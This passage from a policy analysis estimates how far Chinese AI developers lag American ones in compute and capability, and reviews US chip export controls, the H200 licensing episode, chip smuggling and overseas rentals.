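Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. The leader's compute grows by a factor p each year and its algorithms improve by a factor a. The follower learns each of the leader's algorithms d years late and has none of its own. At any moment, then, the leader is ahead in effective compute by a factor of R × a^d. The lag is the time the leader needed to grow by that factor:

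(p × a)^lag = R × a^d

lag = (ln R + d ln a) ÷ (ln p + ln a)

The United States received 72% of new compute and China 10%, a ratio (R) of 7.2. If compute grows about fourfold a year (p = 4), algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold (a = 3), and China learns new algorithms without delay, its lag is ln R ÷ ln(pa) = 1.97 ÷ 2.48 = 0.79 years, or 9.5 months. If China learns the algorithms half a year late, the lag is about 12 months.

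More recent estimates of growth are mostly lower. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, but the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold growth a year and calculate 2.1-fold themselves.

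| Growth of compute (p) | Growth of algorithms (a) | Lag if d = 0 | Lag if d = half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (round figure) | 3 (round figure) | 9.5 months | 12.2 months |
| 4 (OpenAI) | 2.83 | 9.8 months | 12.3 months |
| 3 (world stock, 2025) | 2.83 | 11.1 months | 14.0 months |
| 2.5 (quarterly sales) | 2.83 | 12.1 months | 15.3 months |
| 2.5 (quarterly sales) | 2.1 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |

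As with the index scores, slower growth makes the lag longer. The lag is much less sensitive to the chip counts. Doubling R adds only three to five months, so even a large error in the estimate of smuggled chips would not change the lag much.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

With the middle row's growth rates and d = 0, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 3.5-fold compute advantage, and a five-month lag to a 2.4-fold advantage. Chinese developers are therefore doing as well as if they had two to three times the compute shown in the customs records.

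One possible reason is that national totals are the wrong measure, because many American chips aren't used for frontier models. They are used to select posts for Instagram feeds or run other companies' software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half.

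But comparing single laboratories makes the puzzle worse. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly as much as all Chinese companies combined, including smuggled chips. To limit OpenAI's advantage to 2.4, a single Chinese laboratory would have needed about 700,000 H100e, two fifths of the Chinese total. If the laboratory had 100,000 H100e, slightly less than the largest known Chinese site has today, OpenAI's advantage, R, would be 17 and the predicted lag would be about 16 months.

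*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more optimistic about China's position. It argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals, so national totals don't decide the race. It judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, then the size of the largest American ones, and could possibly keep up as these grew to 300,000 or 500,000. The argument about concentrating chips holds up, but China's publicly known clusters have not kept up so far. Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and the larger VNET campus in Inner Mongolia has 11%.

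Serving customers accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms, so they probably use a larger share of their compute to serve users. As a hypothetical example, if an American laboratory used half its chips to serve users and a Chinese one used a fifth, a tenfold advantage in total compute would become about a sixfold advantage in compute for research and training. Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad would reduce the advantage further.

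Better Chinese algorithms, which the formula ignores, could also help explain a five-month lag. But to explain it on their own, they would have to be about a year ahead of American algorithms, which is hard to believe.

Progress outside pretraining may explain more than any of these. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). If only the other 48% of progress depends on pretraining, and the follower can copy the rest immediately, the lag in the middle row shrinks from 11 months to 5.3.

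That is suspiciously close to the measured figure and shouldn't be taken too literally. RL also needs compute, Chinese developers don't copy everything at once, and Ivanov doubts that the 52% applies to closed models. Still, it gives a reason to expect a short lag, because a follower can pick up much of the improvement that comes after pretraining, partly through distillation, without matching the leader's chips.

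The formula is still useful as a rough estimate of what compute alone would do. But it assumes smooth growth, while developers release models in jumps, and it has no term for data or researchers' skill. It also compares effective compute in use, while the measured lag covers only public models, so unreleased American models may account for some of the missing months.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

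Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the largest past advances in algorithms depended on compute. The formula treats the two as separate, which implies that a follower can catch up on algorithms by reading papers or hiring the right people, however few chips it has.

Better algorithms were estimated to have made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later study looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of them improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of basic design described next, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so many of the improvements evidently fix the same problem.

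The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one word at a time, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with one another. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continued to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be several hundredfold.

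Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes they could account for produced a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws, both of which are more valuable with more compute. At very small compute budgets, the total gain could be as low as 20 times, so a developer with few chips would have gained far less from the same ideas.

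Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from growth in compute. A series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design appears to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but shows no gain when measured against an ordinary transformer.

If all algorithmic progress worked this way, the follower could catch up only by adding chips, and the formula would reduce to lag = ln R ÷ ln p. With R = 7.2, the lag would be 17 months if compute grows fourfold a year and 26 months if it grows 2.5-fold. The measured lag is much shorter, so this extreme assumption is probably false for today's models, or some other very large effect offsets it.

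The study's models had at most 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than a large model today, so its figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. It also ends before reasoning models appeared and did not test improvements in training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that it may have arisen because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed algorithms that suit large scales. If chips became scarce, they might find more ideas that work at small scale. Chinese laboratories have had good reason to look for such ideas since 2022.

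Compute also affects who finds the next improvement. An idea that helps only in large training runs can look useless in small ones, so a laboratory with few chips may discard it, or never learn which of its rival's published ideas work at scale.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the data give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

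METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's newest model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Scaling laws alone would not predict this acceleration, because if compute and algorithms improve at a steady rate, the loss should fall by a little less each year.

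The ratio of seven is high largely because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. OpenAI's president described the March 2026 model in similar terms, and the timing fits the bend in METR's chart.

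The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Raschka asks for a chart of loss against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger runs, but OpenAI has not published one.

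The acceleration is also less clear in what the models can do. Two capability indices show no break in trend matching the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warns that it leaves out RL.

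A one-off catch-up by OpenAI would widen the gap with China once, but if AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself, the gap could keep growing.

### Does AI research by AI make the lead compound?

The argument for compounding rests on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own and now do part of the work of AI research. A laboratory with more chips can run more agents and test more of their ideas. It finds better algorithms sooner, which raises its effective compute and gives it better agents. A lead in chips would then become a growing lead in algorithms, and the follower could never catch up.

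OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI agents in research. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Without help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, stresses that the results are uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of jobs writing inference code.

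OpenAI sells such agents and has an interest in showing that they work, but its September report is fairly restrained. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

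In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion about the direction of change from METR's tests of public models. They add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Sceptics accept that agents are useful but doubt that they caused the recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that still receives new posts, looks at each company's record on Epoch's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The coding agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused the first jump. The simplest reading is that both companies sped up when they began large-scale RL, and Anthropic began later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that the 2024 jump coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of RL and more compute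 for inference. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with AI companies' internal data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Projections from benchmark scores give lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of automated AI research, was off by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence against those forecasts. It is weaker evidence against compounding, because agents that handle only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time, and the success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast.

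Even if AI does speed up research, the lead compounds only if the follower can't learn what the leader discovers. Using the earlier round figures and a starting lag of 9.5 months, suppose the leader's algorithms begin to improve fivefold a year, while the follower's still improve threefold and it learns nothing from the leader. After three years, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from sevenfold to 33-fold, and the lag is 14 months. The lag grows slowly because the leader now makes more progress each month, so a stable lag can hide a rapidly widening gap in ability.

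Suppose instead that every discovery reaches the follower after half a year. If algorithms improve 20-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag falls from 12 months to 9.5, even though the leader's advantage in effective compute rises from 12-fold to 32-fold. The faster algorithms improve, the closer the lag comes to d, the time a discovery takes to reach the follower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related point about developers with small budgets: companies that keep their discoveries to themselves can slow the others' catch-up considerably, but the others still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field.

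Research agents and the experiments that test their ideas compete for the same compute, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which even a huge leap in algorithms brings only a limited gain until the developer has enough training compute to use it. In that case, a Chinese laboratory that obtained the leader's best methods would still have to wait for the chips to run them.

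## The rules on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China

US export rules partly determine how long Chinese laboratories have to wait for chips. The rules have changed every year since 2022, and mostly got stricter until 2025. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Chinese government then let in only tens of thousands of H200s, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

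### How a chip control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods that describes each product by what it can do. For AI chips it uses TPP and performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A limit on TPP alone would let a seller offer several small, efficient chips for the buyer to combine. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip falls under the strictest control if

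TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 and performance density ≥ 5.92.

A lighter control starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

China is in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS reviews licence applications to sell there under a "presumption of denial". Some lawyers consider this an effective ban, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress. The presumption of denial also applies to a company with a Chinese parent, even if its data centre is in Malaysia. The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to several dozen other countries, mainly to stop chips reaching China through them, but BIS presumed approval for those.

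The Entity List restricts named buyers rather than products. US companies need a licence to sell controlled goods, and often any goods, to a company on the list, which includes Huawei and the foundry SMIC. The weakness of such a list is that companies can restructure or sell off businesses. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a group of state-backed buyers. Honor was not put on the list and resumed buying American technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

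The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, the controls would do little, because most AI chips never pass through an American factory. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. BIS applied it to chips made for Huawei in 2020, to AI chips for China in 2022, and to more chips and chipmaking tools in December 2024.

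### Two chips designed to fit the rules

The original rule of October 2022 covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. It had no density test. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the H100.

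| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 GB/s | Controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Free | Free |

The H800's slower link was a mild handicap, since the chip did arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek used it to train the language model that made the company famous. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

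Nvidia responded by selling China the H20. Its TPP is 32 points below the lighter control's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is just below the alternative limit of 3.2. BIS had limited arithmetic performance but not memory or link speed, so Nvidia cut the arithmetic to less than a sixth of an H100's and kept the fast link and high-bandwidth memory. This made the H20 poor for training but good for inference, which depends more on memory.

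### From military chips to a worldwide licensing system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first controls on military grounds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military-civil fusion, a policy of using commercial technology to strengthen the armed forces. A year later, BIS added that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons and surveillance systems. By January 2026, it was also citing the benefits of US leadership in AI.

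In its 2023 revision, BIS answered 43 public comments, including a complaint that the 2022 rule had given companies no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking tools. That fear was well founded, since Chinese firms did stock up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls on it took effect.

Those controls came in December 2024, when BIS restricted sales of HBM to all of China, along with the tools for making it and for advanced packaging, and added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, the restrictions also applied to the South Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM. But the memory controls have a large gap, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, was still not on the Entity List in mid-2026, and CRS notes that it could buy American chipmaking equipment.

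In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The rule exempted 18 partner countries, presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea, and gave most other countries a limited allowance of computing power. It would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The administration wanted to keep Chinese developers from using third countries to get compute they couldn't buy at home.

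The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule would have stifled the spread of AI around the world and was not "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the administration told the company it needed one. Three months later the administration promised to grant the licence, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, on condition that the companies give it 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese regulators were raising security concerns about the H20 and urging companies to avoid it.

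President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is well below these limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is only just below them, so the bureau probably set them to allow the AMD chip.

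The seller had to show that the exports would not delay American orders and that shipments of the chip to China would stay below half of those to US customers. The buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.

The testing also let the government collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States for testing before they could go to China, and they incurred a 25% tariff on entry. The government used an import tariff because the law on export controls forbids fees for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. CRS thinks it debatable whether calling the charge an import tariff solves either problem. It also points out that the chip companies have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won.

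### How the H200 policy turned out

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but no chips had arrived. In July Kessler described exports so far as "minimal".

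The Chinese government was holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, although the US government had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators told companies they could send the rest to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. About 600,000 H200s were there by early November, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

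Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and expected no further sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. Beijing's limits are the obvious explanation, but the US government had issued new rules on remote access the day before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports growing scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week.

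The $2.4 billion in sales is too little to have paid for the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, since each would have cost only $4,000. A server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, or nearly $40,000 per chip including the rest of the machine. At prices near that, $2.4 billion would buy between 60,000 and 100,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile came from sales that Nvidia had not counted in that quarter, or the sources' figure for the stockpile is too high.

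### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls

The United States could not have restricted chipmaking tools effectively by itself. American companies account for 41% of the value added in the industry, and European and Japanese companies for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Some tools have no American maker, such as EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, after negotiations with Washington, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced models of ASML's older type of lithography machine.

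Allied governments also have a reason to keep their rules strict. When BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to tools in December 2024, it exempted countries whose controls matched its own. A government whose controls no longer match therefore risks having the US regulate its companies directly. The American Action Forum finds that US controls have still been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, which lets foreign suppliers take orders that American ones must refuse. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt equally strict controls.

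American exports of chipmaking tools to China haven't collapsed either. By CRS's count, which leaves out sales through other countries, they rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. China has kept buying tools for less advanced chips, and some of those tools also work for advanced ones.

Taiwan matters because TSMC makes chips for almost everyone. The foreign direct product rule has barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but Huawei got around this by ordering through other design companies. CFR estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies this way in 2023 and 2024. At two dies per chip, that is enough for almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, about as many chips as Huawei expects to ship in 2026. The US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying AI chips to Chinese customers in November 2024, and in June 2025 Taiwan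 put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. The largest known failure of the chip controls happened in a friendly country, at a company that was trying to comply, because the rule works only if the manufacturer knows who the final customer is.

### China's countermeasures

China's best means of retaliation is its control over mineral supplies. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In December 2024, a day after the US controls on memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October 2025 it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, the same approach the US takes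 in its foreign direct product rule.

After Trump and Xi reached a trade deal, China suspended the October measures and the mineral ban for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months. The October measures could return after 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026), and the mineral ban could return after 27 January (王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). China never suspended the licence requirement for the first seven rare earths.

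The threat has worked at least once. In May 2025 BIS began to require licences for chip-design software. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. The threat also seems to have had a wider effect. As of July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. It had reportedly held back listings for DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. Kessler answered that enforcing the existing list was important, which may be true but doesn't explain why the department stopped adding Chinese companies to it.

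### To sell or to refuse

Supporters of chip sales make two main arguments. The first is that revenue from China, which made up 20% to 25% of Nvidia's total before the controls, helps to pay for the next generation of chips. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The second argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips and software. Kessler gave the official version when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 rule, saying that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

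The revenue from H200 sales to China turned out to be small. Even 100,000 H200s provide less than half a percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026, and a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring the Treasury about $600 million. Nvidia may earn far more from weaker chips that were already legal to sell there. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. These orders may not all become sales, as Beijing has blocked a card of this type before.

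A deeper problem with the argument from dependence is that if buying American chips makes China dependent on the United States, the Chinese government has a good reason to block the purchases, and American officials had explained the plan in public. When BIS published the rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

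Beijing was also selective about what it let in. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could have fewer than 200,000 H200s in all, for training, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, and the company needs customers for inference. These terms give China help with training, where it needs it most, but bring the United States little revenue and create hardly any Chinese dependence on American chips.

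The case for refusing sales rests mainly on the number of chips involved. CFR, for example, estimated that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029. Four companies splitting those chips could each have built a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then running.

The lag formula roughly estimates that three million H200s would have shortened China's predicted lag by three to five months, which is most of the gap measured in mid-2026. That many chips would have doubled China's compute, which comes to about 2.8 million H100e when its stock at the end of 2025 is added to its own production in 2026. If 100,000 chips actually arrived, which is probably an overestimate, they shortened the predicted lag by about a week.

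The disaster CFR warned of did not happen, largely because China's government stopped companies from buying the chips. US rules would have let the ten or so approved companies buy up to 100,000 H200s each, or about a million in total, with nearly as much computing power as all Chinese chipmakers would produce in 2026. China's government could change its mind, and has a reason to, because the price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

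CFR was less successful in predicting what Beijing would do. It called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, yet Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s, which are far better. Beijing might still be holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, but Chinese companies have been short of compute for a year, which is a large sacrifice for a negotiating tactic. The simpler explanation is that Beijing wants self-sufficiency, as it says, and will accept a few years of slower AI progress to get it.

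China's refusal to buy the chips is awkward for both camps in Washington. Sales can't make China dependent on American chips if it won't buy them, and supporters of controls can't count the chips left in Hong Kong as a success for US policy. Beijing's import limits also don't apply to data centres abroad, where the same Chinese companies can use American chips.

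## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the enforcement of the rules

Chinese developers get access to restricted American chips in two ways. Smugglers bring chips into China, which breaks US law, and cloud companies in other countries rent chips to Chinese customers, which US law generally allowed until 19 November 2026. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure doesn't include rented chips.

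### How much compute smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains and one based on chips for sale in China.

The first estimate starts from public allegations in indictments and newspaper investigations. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the alleged total.

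| Alleged case | Chips | Compute | Share assumed to have reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | 141,000 H100e | half to all |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 H100e | none to all |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 H100e | varies by case |

Epoch AI discounts these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then allows for smuggling that nobody noticed:

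smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate of smuggled compute comes from the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a rough calculation, taking the middle of each range in the table and removing another 20% for reporting errors leaves about 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling. If that is a quarter of the total, the total is about 600,000. It would be about 190,000 if 80% were detected, and 1.5 million if only 10% were. Epoch AI's full simulation gives almost the same range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

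The second estimate is possible because selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

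Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower interval than either has alone. This would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips. The true uncertainty is therefore likely to be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Agreement with other studies doesn't resolve this uncertainty. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, but that figure builds on an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's model of the resale market uses the same work.

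Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled, from about 160,000 H100e in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. Part of the growth came after the US decided in April 2025 to require a licence for the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in roughly the next three months.

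Customs records also suggest that some servers are diverted in Malaysia. China has recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia has recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference warrants investigation, but it doesn't measure smuggling, because goods often pass through a third port for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips.

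Without smuggled chips, Chinese companies would have owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 1.7 million. With compute growing threefold a year and algorithms improving 2.83-fold, the lag formula implies that the extra chips shortened China's predicted lag by about three months. Epoch AI's interval gives a range of about 1.5 to 5.5 months. Even the low end is far more than the reduction of about a week from the licensed H200s.

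### The Supermicro prosecution

Supermicro is an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The US Justice Department has indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. The front company had nowhere to store or use so many machines.

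The size of the alleged scheme is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that is about 29,000 H100e, or a fifth of the compute in the table. Other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the servers reached China. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, most of the allegations on its list had not yet been tested in court.

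In this case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Other investigations may be under way but not yet public, which is one reason to think the public cases understate the total.

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The departments were defending their own record, which they describe as "extremely strong". But the number of defendants can't show whether enforcement is working, because more charges could mean that investigators are catching a larger share of smugglers or that there are more smugglers to catch.

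### Why renting was legal

A company can rent computing power from a chip abroad without moving the chip across a border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company needed a licence to own advanced chips in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner.

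Chinese developers rented chips abroad, which gave them access to newer chips than they could legally import. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but took another 18 months to issue a replacement. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

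Nvidia began to restrict rentals shortly before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. The price of a rack of B300s on the Chinese black market had climbed to $2.8 million. The increase may reflect tighter supply, but growing demand for AI would also have raised prices.

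### The rule of November 2026

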